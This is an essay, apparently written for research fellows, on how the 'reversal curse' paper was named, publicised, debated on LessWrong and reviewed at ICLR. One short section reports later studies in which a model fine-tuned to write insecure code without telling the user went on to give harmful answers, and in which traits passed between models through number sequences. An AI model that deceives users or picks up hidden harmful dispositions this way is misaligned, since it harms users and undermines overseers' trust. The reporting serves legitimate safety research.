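The definition doesn't mention relations or the meaning of "is", so the objection about apples doesn't apply. It also covers failures that nobody would think to call reversals. Suppose a model has memorised a database of soccer players in which each entry begins with the player's name. If a user asks for players with a certain nationality and position, the model may invent some, because it was never trained to go from attributes to names.

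The definition is less useful as a test. It has no threshold, and a real model's predictions in two different orders will rarely match exactly, so almost any real model has the factorization curse if the definition is taken literally. It works better as an explanation of the reversal curse than as a replacement for it.

The same paper contains an experiment that bears on the MATS team's title. If the problem is that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", an obvious response is to teach them to swap everything. Kitouni and colleagues made chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C, then asked what comes after B and what comes before it. A model trained on plain swapped copies got 54% and 53% right, and 44% of the time it gave the entity from the wrong side. A model trained with marker tokens around the swapped copies got 100% on both questions.

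"Factorization curse" has not replaced the older name. The 2026 papers still have "reversal curse" in their titles, as does the paper by Kitouni and colleagues, whose subtitle is *Which Tokens You Predict Underlie the Reversal Curse and More*.

### Do titles affect citations?

It would be useful to know whether naming a finding gets it more citations than describing it does, but researchers have mostly studied a related question, the wording of titles.

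The most careful of these studies is on three-part phrases, such as "Envy, inequality and fertility". In *Pattern, Perception, and Performance*, Bornmann and Wohlrabe (2025) compared 235,330 articles in economics and 93,713 in medicine and the life sciences. After adjusting for features of the paper, the journal and the date, they estimated that such a phrase is associated with 3.5 extra citations in economics and 32 in medicine. The association in medicine remained after they also adjusted for experts' ratings of each paper's quality. But the raw averages in medicine were 175 citations with such a phrase and 168 without, a gap of only 7, so the estimate of 32 depends heavily on the statistical model and is quite uncertain.

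Other effects are smaller or less consistent. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022), a review, cites a study of 312,879 economics articles in which a question mark in the title was associated with 1.64 extra citations. John Hudson of the University of Bath studied about 155,000 articles that British universities had submitted for assessment. Times Higher Education's *Long research titles 'have lower impact'* reports that longer titles were associated with fewer citations in ten of eleven subject groupings, though less markedly in computer science. The Royal Society's *The advantage of shorter titles* (2015) summarises another large study, in which shorter titles kept their advantage for papers from 2007 to 2010 after the researchers allowed for the journal's prestige, but not for papers from 2011 to 2013. According to The Scientist, Julian Sienkiewicz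 and Eduardo Altmann found that features of titles and abstracts affect the most-cited papers differently from ordinary ones, so averages may be a poor guide to writing a highly cited paper.

Acronyms are probably the closest thing to a coined name that anyone has counted, and expectations about their effect on citations conflict. The literature review in *Pot, kettle* (2020) lists specific acronyms among the features associated with more citations. *Text and Team* (2022) set out to test whether acronyms reduce citations in software engineering, on the grounds that they make a paper seem less relevant and appealing.

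None of these studies assigned titles at random, and researchers who choose titles carefully may also do more careful research. The evidence is therefore consistent with a good name helping a little, but it can't support the claim that the name made the reversal curse famous.

### Two later labels

Evans later co-authored two 2025 papers whose labels make much larger claims. In the first, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this "emergent misalignment". In the second, Alex Cloud and colleagues had a model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generate sequences of numbers. They found that a second model fine-tuned on the numbers picked up the trait, and called this "subliminal learning".

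The word "misalignment" in "emergent misalignment" makes a judgement about safety. It suggests that the model has acquired bad aims, when the observation is that it gives bad answers. There were reasons for that interpretation, but "reversal curse" contains nothing like it. "Emergent" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it often refers to abilities that appear only in larger models, while here it means that broad behaviour arose from narrow training. The label leaves out the narrow training, which is the surprising part. The title of the *Nature* version no longer included the label.

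"Subliminal" is a metaphor from human psychology, where it describes a stimulus too faint or brief for a person to notice. It quickly conveys that the trait isn't visible in the data. But it also suggests a hidden message that any model might absorb, when the transfer largely depends on the two models starting from the same base model. Someone who knows only the name will worry about the wrong cases, such as one company's model picking up traits from another company's.

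Of the three, only "reversal curse" contains its own test. It is also the least interesting to a safety researcher who hears it cold.

### Tests for a name

These are cheap to run before a paper goes out, and a fellow could do all of them in an afternoon.

- Tell the name, and nothing else, to a colleague outside the project and have them guess the experiment. "Reversal curse" would do well. "Inverse search" would probably send them off to think about databases.
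- Search for the phrase. *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature* counts 1.1 million distinct acronyms in titles and abstracts published since 1950, so a short name may well be taken. An ordinary word with an existing technical meaning, like "emergent", causes the same trouble and is harder to spot.
- Put a one-sentence definition in the abstract, including the conditions and the result that would count as an exception. The MATS team had one, but they put the formula in a footnote, and within two months other researchers were calling the concept ambiguous.
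- Look for the silliest example that fits the subtitle. "The apple is red" takes about a minute to find. Something like "models trained on a name followed by a description can't recover the name" is clumsier than "A is B", but it would have saved the authors a good deal of explaining.
- Go through the name word by word and ask which experiment supports each one. If a word stands for a cause, a motive or a forecast, there should be evidence for that as well as for the effect.
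- Suppose that somebody fixes the problem next year, or finds it in a different kind of model, and check that people could still use the name without confusion. "Reversal curse" survives the fix, as a name for what ordinary training does. It has coped less well with diffusion models.

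## Announcing the result on Twitter

Evans announced the paper on 22 September 2023, a day after it appeared on arXiv, in a thread of 14 posts on Twitter (now X). People see the first post of a thread in their feeds and have to click to see the others, so an author can't count on them reading past the first.

### The thread

In the 42-word first post, Evans asked whether a language model trained on "A is B" generalizes to "B is A". He gave an example that needs no technical knowledge: can a model trained only on "George Washington was the first US president" answer "Who was the first US president?" He ended the post with the answer, "they cannot". He then gave the method, the score of about 0% and the name "reversal curse".

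Evans's announcement gave an example before the jargon and the name "reversal curse", which suits readers new to the work. They already knew who the first president was, so they could see what was odd about the result and understand the name when they reached it. The abstract by Berglund and colleagues opens with "a surprising failure of generalization in auto-regressive large language models", which means little to most people.

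Readers can't use the Washington example to check the result themselves, because every model on the market was trained on that fact in both orders and will answer correctly. The claim depends on the words "trained only on", and a reader who skips them and tries the example in ChatGPT will think the paper is wrong.

The article *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son*, on the AI news site The Decoder, preserves several of the later posts. In one, Evans pointed out that texts containing "A is B" tend to contain "B is A" as well. He wrote that models "completely fail to meta-learn this pattern", meaning that they don't learn it and apply it to new facts. Increasing model size from 350 million to 175 billion weights made no difference. In another post, he noted that people have a similar difficulty, since reciting the alphabet backwards is harder than reciting it forwards.

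In the thread, Evans reported 519 facts about famous people that a model could reproduce in only one direction, but that number looks wrong. GPT-4 named the celebrity in 33% of the team's 1,573 parent-child pairs, which is about 519 successes and 1,054 failures, so 519 looks like the number of facts GPT-4 knew in *both* directions. The team may have had a stricter rule for counting one-way facts. Otherwise somebody swapped the two groups, and there were about twice as many one-way facts as Evans announced.

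Evans opened two later threads without a question. In February 2025, he introduced emergent misalignment by calling the results surprising and reporting that the fine-tuned model had started admiring Nazis. That July, he introduced subliminal learning as another surprising result. He probably didn't ask a question because few people had ever wondered whether training on numbers could make a model like owls. A question works best when most readers will confidently give the wrong answer, as they do when asked whether a model trained on "A is B" learns "B is A".

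### The first weeks

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher who used to run AI at Tesla, responded on Twitter that the knowledge of language models is more "patchy" than you'd expect. *LLM suffer from the Reversal Curse*, in the AI newsletter Ben's Bites, paraphrases him as saying that a model learns a thing in the direction in which it came up and may not generalize when asked from another direction. He called the reversal curse a special case of this and said the name was cool. His reading stays close to the experiments, describing how models store what they know without implying anything about whether they can reason.

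Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, wished he had written the paper himself. In an essay on it, he drew the much larger conclusion that AI needs new mechanisms, perhaps neuro-symbolic ones. He had argued in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks can't freely generalize universal relationships because they have no variables. A conventional program can store the rule "if x is y, then y is x" and apply it to any x and y, including new ones. Marcus traced the point to a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that anyone who understands a in relation to b can also understand b in relation to a.

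Models can answer the reversed question when the fact is in the prompt, which they shouldn't be able to do if they had no way to represent the reversed relation. Evans had sent Marcus a summary of this result, and Marcus replied that the model was matching a template and that users shouldn't have to ask in a special way to get the answer they need. This is a fair complaint about how training stores facts, but it doesn't establish a limit on what networks can represent.

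Marcus also argued that one counterexample is enough, just as the number 9 refutes the claim that all odd numbers are prime. That works only against a universal claim, but hardly anyone claims that language models always generalize correctly. He was more persuasive about the comparison with people, writing in a footnote that he wouldn't want a calculator to be worse at awkward multiplications just because humans are.

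Evans told Marcus he was "excited to get more eyes on this result" and that some people had been very surprised that models could have such a basic limitation. Marcus noticed that the first version of the paper left out the older literature, which was useful to learn before peer review.

The Language Log post on Berglund and colleagues argued that the result supports neuro-symbolic AI, or at least counts against the idea that ever-larger models will solve everything. The evidence supports the weaker claim better, since making GPT-3 500 times larger hadn't helped. One of the blog's readers was reminded of *Brave New World*, in which a child taught in their sleep can recite that the Nile is the longest river in Africa but can't say which river is the longest.

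On the Tuesday after the thread, the economics blog Marginal Revolution put the paper at the top of its daily list of links, *Tuesday assorted links* (2023). The entry reads "The Reversal Curse (LLMs)" and has no comment, so readers who didn't click the link saw the paper's name but not its finding.

Skeptical responses took longer to appear. In October, *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023) described the result as neither surprising nor worrying, and proposed that the effect comes from how networks look up knowledge, not from any weakness in reasoning. Neel Nanda and Karpathy gave similar explanations. In November, Mayne's *Is the Reversal Curse Real?* (2023) still called it an "apparent failure".

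### What went wrong in transit

The opening of the Ben's Bites newsletter is almost a copy of Evans's first post and is accurate, but the parts in the writer's own words contain mistakes. The writer said that models "cannot reverse causal statements", which might lead readers to conclude that the team had tested whether models understand cause and effect. The statements were not causal; one, for example, was that Washington was the first president. The writer also gave Tom Cruise's mother as an example of the training data. The researchers trained models on invented people, and only questioned GPT-4 about the Cruise family.

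The newsletter credited "a team from Oxford University", which fits Evans but leaves out the MATS fellows among Berglund and colleagues. The Decoder's writer named only Evans, and Marcus named Berglund and Evans. None of the three mentioned the fellowship. You would expect this when a senior author posts the announcement, because a journalist in a hurry will credit the person who posted it. The omission matters more to the fellows than to Evans, since they are about to apply for jobs.

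The Decoder's writer also garbled Karpathy's remark. According to the article, models generalize in one direction "within the context window" but not in others. The context window is the text a model is processing, and Karpathy meant the text it processes during training. Models can easily reverse a fact stated in a user's prompt, as the same writer explains a few paragraphs earlier.

Near the end of his essay, Marcus complains that a model can know that Tom is Mary Lee's son and still not work out that Mary Lee is Tom's mother. In ordinary English, this is backwards, because GPT-4 can name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee's son. The sentence is defensible if you look only at word order, since "Tom is Mary Lee's son" starts with Tom and the model knows the link from Tom to Mary Lee, but few readers will take it that way. Marcus had quoted Evans's correct summary earlier in the essay,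 so he had understood the result. The example is easy to scramble because "son" and "mother" have a direction of their own, separate from the order of the names.

When someone shared the thread on a discussion forum, one reader complained that he could see only the 42 words and a picture, with no mention of a paper, and had to find it through Evans's homepage. The person who shared the thread had asked whether a model that *knows* A is B also knows that B is A, leaving out the condition about training. Another reader called the claim a logical fallacy, since B needn't be A, and wondered how far to trust the paper. A third worked out that the finding was about facts learned in training, and that models can reverse a fact given in the prompt.

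### Tom Cruise's mother

The example most people remember is Tom Cruise's mother, not Washington. It was in the abstract and in The Decoder's headline, and unlike the Washington example, it was one readers could test. In 2023, anyone with access to GPT-4 could ask who Tom Cruise's mother was, then open a new chat, ask who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, and see it fail. The Decoder's writer tried this and got the same result.

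An example like this is vivid because the reader can picture the mistake. But it is a good test only if nothing besides the reversal curse could plausibly explain the mistake, and here at least three other things could.

- Cruise's mother goes by several names. When the question is who she is, GPT-4 can answer with whichever name it knows best. When the question starts from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", it needs to know her under exactly that name.
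- GPT-4's developers trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. When The Decoder's writer asked about Pfeiffer's son, GPT-4 also gave an answer about respecting the "privacy of non-public persons". A refusal looks like ignorance if you only count correct answers.
- "Tom Cruise" points to one very famous man, while "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" could be any number of people. As a commenter on the LessWrong post by Berglund, Tong and colleagues observed, even a conventional program would find the reverse question harder, since it would have to search the children of everyone with that name.

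Readers on two sites also objected that Tom Cruise's mother might have more than one son. This doesn't apply to Cruise, who has three sisters and no brothers, but it does apply to other families in the data.

None of these problems affects the experiment with invented people, because Uriah Hawthorne has only one name and no privacy to protect. The example that persuaded the public therefore came from the weaker experiment. A co-author agreed on LessWrong that the example was "not well chosen". The team hadn't known about the mother's other names when they published.

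By then, critics were testing the paper's claim with facts about Tom Cruise. According to a LessWrong commenter's summary of one post, its author had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a made-up fact about Cruise, and the model could sometimes go from the description back to his name. This didn't work for the invented name Uriah Hawthorne. A co-author replied that training on a single name may just teach the model to say "Tom Cruise" more often, whatever the question. The team had controlled for this in its own experiments by comparing against random names.

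Another commenter suggested a better test for readers to try themselves. The reader picks a minor celebrity whose parent has a different surname and checks that the model can name the parent. The reader then opens a separate chat and asks who the parent's child is, without mentioning the celebrity. With the added condition that the parent is known by one name, these instructions would have fitted into a post of the thread. The model might still refuse on privacy grounds, but the reader would see the refusal.

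### Does tweeting a paper raise its citations?

The closest evidence for machine learning is from Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*. They studied the accounts of AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, the only two they could find that regularly share new arXiv papers with a large audience and don't mainly promote their own work. For each paper these accounts had shared, they looked for an unshared one from the same year and venue, with a similar topic and a similar number and standing of authors.

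| Account | Matched papers | Median citations, shared | Median citations, not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 6,890 | 24 | 14 |
| Komatsuzaki | 955 | 31 | 12 |

The obvious objection is that AK and Komatsuzaki choose papers people were going to like anyway. Weissburg and colleagues tried to deal with this by using peer-review scores, on the assumption that a tweet doesn't change what reviewers think. Shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely than unshared ones to be in the more-cited half, and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. They then subtracted the corresponding gap in review scores:

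estimated effect = gap in citations − gap in review scores

The effect got smaller but stayed clearly above zero at every cut-off they tried. The subtraction works only if whatever makes shared papers more attractive raises review scores as much as it raises citations. I doubt this holds for a paper like this one.

Reviewers mostly reward sound work, but a result can collect citations just because people enjoy repeating it to their colleagues. Review scores were also available for only 939 of 7,222 pairs.

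Randomised trials avoid this problem, because chance decides which papers get a tweet. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful one. In it, 11 life scientists with about 15,000 followers on average each took one journal. Every month for ten months, they each drew five new papers at random, tweeted one and kept the other four as controls, which gave 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls. On the day of the tweet, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls, but the difference faded within days. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant.

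Branch and colleagues also review four earlier trials, which disagree with one another:

| Papers | Promotion | Effect on citations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 in public health | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.11 against 3.65, not significant | Only 403 Twitter followers at the start |
| 694 in cardiology journals | Twitter | 12% more | Promoted papers were also free to read for a day |
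| Four a day | 13 Twitter accounts | Rise of 3.1 against 0.7 in a year | An outside reanalysis found no benefit, which the authors dispute |
| 48 in the journal *Cephalalgia* | Press releases, graphics, Twitter, Reddit and more | 11% to 19% more, depending on the database | Small, and much more than tweeting |

The trial by Branch and colleagues is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it would easily have detected a doubling of citations. That doesn't refute the machine-learning study, because the settings differ a lot. The biologists tweeted papers that were already out in journals, while AK and Komatsuzaki shared half of theirs within 24 hours of their appearance on arXiv, in a field where many people find papers through Twitter. None of these studies tested anything like Evans's 14-post explanation of his own team's paper. A fellow can reasonably expect a thread to bring readers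 in the first few days, and it may also bring extra citations. That is enough reason to spend an afternoon writing one.

### Writing for people who read one post

In the trial, each of the biologists' tweets got an average of 2,973 views and 18 clicks through to the paper, or about one click per 160 views. Most of the audience for a result will see only the post, so the post has to include the conditions under which the claim is true.

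Evans's first post had the most important condition, "trained only on", but it left out the name, the link and the fact that models can reverse what is in the prompt. All of these fit within Twitter's basic limit of 280 characters:

> We fine-tuned GPT-3 on made-up facts like "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". On questions like "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?" it scored about 0%. With the fact in the prompt, it can answer. We call this the Reversal Curse. [link]

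This version would have saved the forum reader a search, and it makes the objection about apples harder to raise. But it is duller than the original, and fewer people would probably have stopped to read it. A compromise is to keep the 42 words and put everything else in the picture, which stayed attached when the rest of the thread was lost. The picture could show one training sentence, the failed question, and the same question answered correctly when the fact is in the prompt, with the paper's title, the fellows' names and the programme's name underneath.

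## Posting to LessWrong

On 23 September 2023, the day after the Twitter thread, Berglund, Tong and colleagues posted the result on LessWrong. The site began as a forum about human reasoning, and anyone can sign up and comment. The same post is on the Alignment Forum, where only members can post.

The team's post consisted mostly of the paper's abstract and introduction, with an excerpt on human memory and links to the paper, the code and the Twitter thread. The main new text was a three-sentence note under the abstract. In it, the team acknowledged that GPT-4 could sometimes name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if the user worded the prompt differently, but they expected it to fail reliably on less famous people whose parents have a different surname, such as the actor Gabriel Macht.

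The note also gives GPT-4's score on reversed questions as 28%, a few lines below an abstract that gives 33%. Berglund and colleagues kept both numbers in the final paper. For the 33%, a question counted as correct if GPT-4 answered it correctly at least once in ten attempts. The 28% may be the average over all ten, which is how the team scored GPT-3.5 in the same chart, but they don't explain the figure.

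The LessWrong post added nothing about alignment. Its introduction has a paragraph on why the reversal curse matters, but it is about logical deduction and learning patterns from training data. The post did not mention that the team found the effect while studying situational awareness, which Evans explained in the comments.

The post received 74 comments. LessWrong readers vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it. The question about capabilities, which the team had to answer in the comments, scored 18 for being worth reading and −1 for agreement. Readers apparently thought it was a good question but were not persuaded that the work was harmful.

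### Nanda's look-up table

Neel Nanda commented that the result was "pretty unsurprising" to someone who studies the inner workings of models, and linked to a Twitter thread explaining why. A transformer processes text in layers. Attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones, and neurons respond to particular patterns and influence what the model writes. Nanda suggested that a model recalls Tom Cruise's mother roughly like this:

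1. An early attention head copies the information that the previous word was "Tom" to the position of "Cruise".
2. A neuron at that position switches on when the current word is "Cruise" and the previous one is "Tom".
3. The neuron pushes the model towards writing "Mary", and also records that "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" should come next.
4. Later attention heads carry that record forward, so the model finishes the name.

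A neuron has one set of weights for what it detects and another for what it writes. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" strengthens a neuron that detects Tom Cruise and writes Mary Lee Pfeiffer. To answer the reversed question, the model needs a neuron that detects her and writes him, which uses different weights that the training step doesn't change.

This also explains why models can reverse a fact in the prompt. They don't need a stored entry for it, because an attention head can copy any name from an earlier sentence. It would also explain why a GPT-3 model 500 times larger did no better, since a bigger table has more entries but each still works in one direction.

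The idea wasn't entirely new. Berglund and colleagues had briefly sketched a mechanism, citing research that treats these layers as a memory in which the model looks up a value by its key. Nanda added the details of the mechanism and the contrast with facts in the prompt. He was also more pessimistic about whether a model could store a fact symmetrically. Berglund and colleagues had left that possibility open, but Nanda couldn't see a reasonable way for a transformer to do it.

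Another commenter agreed but offered a toy design in which a model represents two names for the same thing as opposite vectors, so that B = −A, and treats "is" as multiplication by −1. This works in both directions for a pair but fails for three names. If B = −A and C = −A, then B and C are the same vector, and multiplying B by −1 gives only A, when it should also be able to give C.

Nanda reasoned from what people already knew about transformers and didn't report an experiment. Later theory has mostly supported him. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* traces the failure, in two simplified models, to weights that grow from A to B without growing from B to A. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* instead attributes it to inconsistent and entangled representations of concepts in transformers. The two explanations are compatible, because a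 model that represents Tom Cruise differently when reading and writing his name will need a separate entry for each. But Nanda's remark that he couldn't think of a fix was too pessimistic, since the identity bridge gives a small model the missing entry without showing it any reversed facts.

### The experiment they hadn't run

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who has followed language models closely for years, noticed that the team's list of training set-ups left out the one he thought most obvious, which was reversing the text. He suggested reversing half of the training texts at random, which he thought might have little downside.

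In 2024, Gwern returned to the thread with a list of new papers. Two found that models trained to look in both directions are much less affected by the reversal curse, and two others, one of them by Golovneva and colleagues, found the same for ordinary models trained on reversed text. The thread therefore contains both a prediction and its result, which is rare and makes it more useful.

He also called the work "half-baked" relative to the attention it got, including the link on Marginal Revolution. If the untested fix had failed, he wrote, people would have had to rethink a lot of the discussion. He later edited the comment to add "looking like they do fix it".

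The edit answers the factual question as most people expected, but the criticism was that the team published before anyone knew the answer. The missing experiment didn't matter for the team's central claim, because reversed text supplies the other order. It mattered much more to readers who wanted to know whether the flaw was deep. The team had listed models that aren't auto-regressive as an open question, and testing a small one would have taken little effort. Or they could have written in the post that they expected reversed text to work but hadn't tried it.

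### Ways to test it, and ways to cheat

The recipe for using a minor celebrity to test a chatbot for the curse works only if the celebrity's name stays out of the second conversation. Other comments show that a model can answer correctly once the name appears. One reader asked GPT-4 who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was and told it to list some famous people and their mothers if it didn't know. This usually produced the right answer. Another spent about ten minutes adjusting a multiple-choice question that included Tom Cruise as an option, and offered the result as evidence that GPT-3.5 has trouble retrieving the fact but can handle the logic.

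In the first case, GPT-4 recalled the fact in the direction it knew, which put both names into the conversation, and then reversed it there, as the reversal curse predicts. The commenter who found the trick expected that a more capable model could learn to do it unprompted. Anyone using the recipe on a model that reasons before it answers should therefore turn the reasoning off, or at least read it, before concluding that the model no longer has the reversal curse.

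The result reminded a third reader of an old puzzle. ChatGPT had once told them that the physicist Ed Witten never won a Fields Medal, but it listed him when they asked who won the medal in 1990.

### Do people have it too?

Berglund and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people find it harder to recall a sequence backwards than forwards, but they know of no human effect as stark as a score of zero. On LessWrong, one reader predicted that the celebrity test would work on people, because we file the information under the celebrity and not under the parent. Another proposed checking this by asking one large group who Tom Cruise's mother is and a different group who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, since anyone who has just answered one question can easily answer the other.

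Caspar Oesterheld predicted the opposite result. He thought many people would recognise the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer without being able to recall it, so they would do better when the question contained it. For the same reason, he expected more people to be able to say who was born in Ulm than where Einstein was born. He suggested testing pairs in which both halves are equally familiar. This is a good objection to using celebrities to test either people or models, because someone can know a link without being able to recall a rare name. One reader offered to try a small version of the experiment, but the thread contains no results.

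Evans guessed that people also learn in one direction but rehearse what they want to remember, an idea he called highly speculative. Someone learning Spanish repeats "casa, house, casa, house" and so hears both orders. Nanda thought that people first recall a fact and then reason about it, much as a model reasons about a fact in its prompt. In either case, people could store facts in one direction and still seem free of the curse.

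Another commenter claimed that children under about seven don't automatically infer "B is A" either. The findings they listed were mostly about a different skill, understanding that rearranging a row of objects doesn't change how many there are.

### "Is the Reversal Curse Real?"

The most technical argument in the thread was over Mayne's blog post of November 2023. Daniel Paleka, a commenter who found the post unclear, took it to claim that a model can sometimes learn the reverse direction if the experimenter splits the training data differently and uses a famous name.

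The first point depends on a detail of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which accepted each training example in two parts, a prompt and a completion. Suppose the prompt is "Uriah Hawthorne is" and the completion is "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". If A is the name and B the description, training can reward the model for one of two things:

- completion only: log P(B | A)
- prompt and completion: log P(A) + log P(B | A)

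In the first case the model sees the name many times but is never trained to produce it, so it would be no surprise if it couldn't answer "Uriah Hawthorne" when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. As Paleka read it, Mayne had put the whole sentence in the completion and believed that the team had trained only on the completion.

One of the authors replied that they had trained on both the prompts and the completions and had said so in the appendix, although "maybe we should have emphasized this more clearly". The appendix says "We do not mask loss on prompts", which is correct but easy to miss. Paleka said he would cross out his original comment. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, had made the same assumption, and he advised people doing this kind of work to be careful about exactly which text they train on.

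The famous name was still a problem because, as the authors objected, the model may just have learned to say "Tom Cruise" more often. To show that it has learned the reverse fact, an experimenter has to show that the name became more likely after the right description than after a wrong one.

Berglund and colleagues had run such a test with a single name, a set-up closer to Mayne's than their main experiment. They trained Llama-1 on 30 wordings of one fact about an invented director, Daphne Barrington. The model predicted the reversed completion about equally well after her description and after prompts taken from other examples. Mayne could have run the same control on Tom Cruise in a few minutes. Without it, we can't tell learning from repetition in his result.

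Paleka's broader worry was that OpenAI doesn't guarantee its fine-tuning service will keep working the same way, and could start training models on the reverse direction without telling anyone. The authors couldn't fully answer this. Their best protection was having repeated the experiment on Llama-1, which they fine-tuned themselves.

Evans and one commenter also corrected each other on smaller points. The commenter thought the smallest GPT-3 had 125 million weights, and Evans replied that it has 350 million. The commenter also asked about texts that name Daphne Barrington, describe her film and then continue with "She". Evans answered that a text which returns to the name after the description contains both orders, so the curse doesn't apply. The commenter pointed out that "she" isn't her name. The team's definition doesn't cover pronouns. Most biographies are written this way, so testing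 such texts would have been a useful follow-up experiment.

### What to add to the paper

The group had already made a safety argument in *Taken out of context*, the paper that led to this one, and Evans referred LessWrong readers to its second section. The abstract of the reversal paper doesn't show alignment readers why they should care about the result, so the post needed an extra paragraph. For some of the group's later papers, the abstract is enough. The abstract of *Connecting the Dots*, from 2024, starts with the idea of making models safer by removing dangerous knowledge from their training data, then turns to whether a model could piece that knowledge together from hints. Emergent misalignment is about harmful behaviour from the start.

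That paragraph could have explained how the team found the effect and what they were studying at the time. A second could have listed what they hadn't tried, starting with reversed text, and stated that the model was trained to predict every word of each document. Including other people's predictions would also have helped. When a reader asked whether the result was surprising, Evans replied that many of the AI researchers he had talked to before publishing were surprised. Another reader would have confidently predicted the opposite result for the largest models. If the team had written down a dozen such guesses beforehand, they could have told Nanda and the other unsurprised readers how many were wrong.

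The authors spent hours answering comments and learned a lot from them. Two careful readers misunderstood how the team had trained the model, a strong hint that reviewers might too. One author mentioned that someone had sent them a neuroscience paper on how animals learn sequences. The final version of the reversal curse paper cites a study of primates that often fail to reverse what they have learned, which is probably the same paper.

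In a reply to Gwern, Evans also described a kind of inference he cared about more than reversal. He asked whether a model could work out that a coin is biased if the results of many flips were scattered across its training documents. *Connecting the Dots*, which came out nine months later, includes an experiment on almost exactly this question. Evans may have had the idea already, but the exchange prompted him to write it down.

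A fellow who answers questions in the comments should copy the important answers into the post. The Alignment Forum now lists the first author as "Deleted user", and several replies on LessWrong, including those about Mayne's experiment, no longer show a name.

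## Submitting to machine-learning venues

The preprint came out a week before the 28 September 2023 deadline for ICLR 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations. In machine learning, conferences fill most of the role that journals have in other sciences. Authors submit full papers, anonymous reviewers score them, and the organisers publish the ones they accept. For ICLR 2024, the reviews came back on 10 November. Authors then had about two weeks to reply and upload a revised paper, and they heard the decision in January. Karpathy and Marcus had given their opinions of the paper long before the reviews were due.

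### The workshops

While ICLR was still considering the paper, the team presented the work at NeurIPS workshops in New Orleans in December. Workshops are one-day meetings attached to the main conference, with their own organisers and calls for papers, and lighter reviewing. Most don't publish formal proceedings, so a team can usually present work at one while a main conference is still reviewing it.

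One of the two was NeurIPS's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB)* workshop, which focused on failures. In the call for papers, the organisers noted that excitement about large models might suggest all the interesting problems were solved, and they invited authors to "cooly reflect on this optimism". A workshop like this suits a negative result.

The other workshop, Attributing Model Behavior at Scale, was for people who trace a model's behavior back to its causes, such as particular training documents. Grosse's group used one such method, influence functions. Berglund and colleagues had no controlled evidence about pretraining, and the people most likely to be able to get some were at this workshop. The NeurIPS site lists the paper by Berglund and colleagues a third time, with the same abstract but no workshop named. This entry may be a duplicate.

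A workshop poster gives a fellow a few hours of conversation with people who chose to attend a meeting on that subject. Most hiring committees give it much less weight than a main-conference paper, but the acceptance comes sooner. NeurIPS workshops sent out their decisions by about the end of October, and applications to most American doctoral programmes are due in December. A fellow applying that winter could list the workshop acceptances while the ICLR submission was still undecided.

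In December, the abstract by Berglund and colleagues on the workshop's page still used the original wording, "a basic failure of logical deduction", although LessWrong readers had objected to it for more than two months.

### What an ICLR poster is worth

ICLR accepted the paper as a poster, and the authors presented it in Vienna in May 2024. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2024 Statistics*, the conference received 7,304 submissions and accepted 2,260, or 31%. Authors withdrew 1,655 papers, which had a low average score, and ICLR accepted about 40% of the remaining papers.

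Four in five of the papers ICLR accepted were posters. There were 1,807 posters, 367 "spotlights" and 86 talks. The average poster scored 6.25 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold, so reviewers on balance thought the typical poster was just good enough to accept. The reversal curse paper was accepted as a poster, although the result was one of the most discussed of that autumn.

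The scores are also noisy. According to Paper Copilot, at least one accepted poster averaged 3.6 and at least one rejected paper averaged 8. When the organisers of NeurIPS 2021 gave a sample of submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and the organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if they ran the process again. An ICLR rejection therefore gives a fellow some information about the paper, but less than it seems to at the time.

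Main-conference acceptance matters more for the fellows' careers than for the result's influence. Other researchers were already citing the preprint, and Evans had an established reputation. Acceptance gave Berglund, Tong, Kaufmann and Stickland a peer-reviewed publication that a hiring committee can recognise without knowing anything about alignment or MATS.

ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers but lets authors post preprints, so any reviewer who had seen Evans's thread knew who wrote the reversal curse paper. Reviewers may be kinder to a paper they have heard praised, or harsher to one they think got too much attention, and it is hard to guess which effect was larger here. Until January 2024, the main computational linguistics conferences barred authors from posting or publicising a preprint between a month before the deadline and the decision. Under that rule, Evans's thread could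 have disqualified the paper from review. Fellows should check a venue's current policy before they announce anything.

### The two versions

The version of the paper in the ICLR proceedings differs from the September preprint in several ways:

| | September 2023 | ICLR 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Title and label | "The Reversal Curse", with the "A is B" subtitle | Unchanged |
| Example in the abstract | Olaf Scholz, ninth Chancellor of Germany | Valentina Tereshkova, first woman in space |
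| "Failure of logical deduction" | Twice in the abstract, and in the introduction | In the introduction only, as one perspective |
| Models can reverse a fact in the prompt | In the introduction | In the abstract too |
| GPT-4's trouble with celebrities' parents | The abstract names the curse as the likely cause | The abstract gives only the scores |
| Experiment on instructions | Outside the main text | In the main text |
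| 40,000 training documents; prompt tuning | Absent | Added |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Not cited | Cited |

Prompt tuning trains a short stretch of input, not the model's weights.

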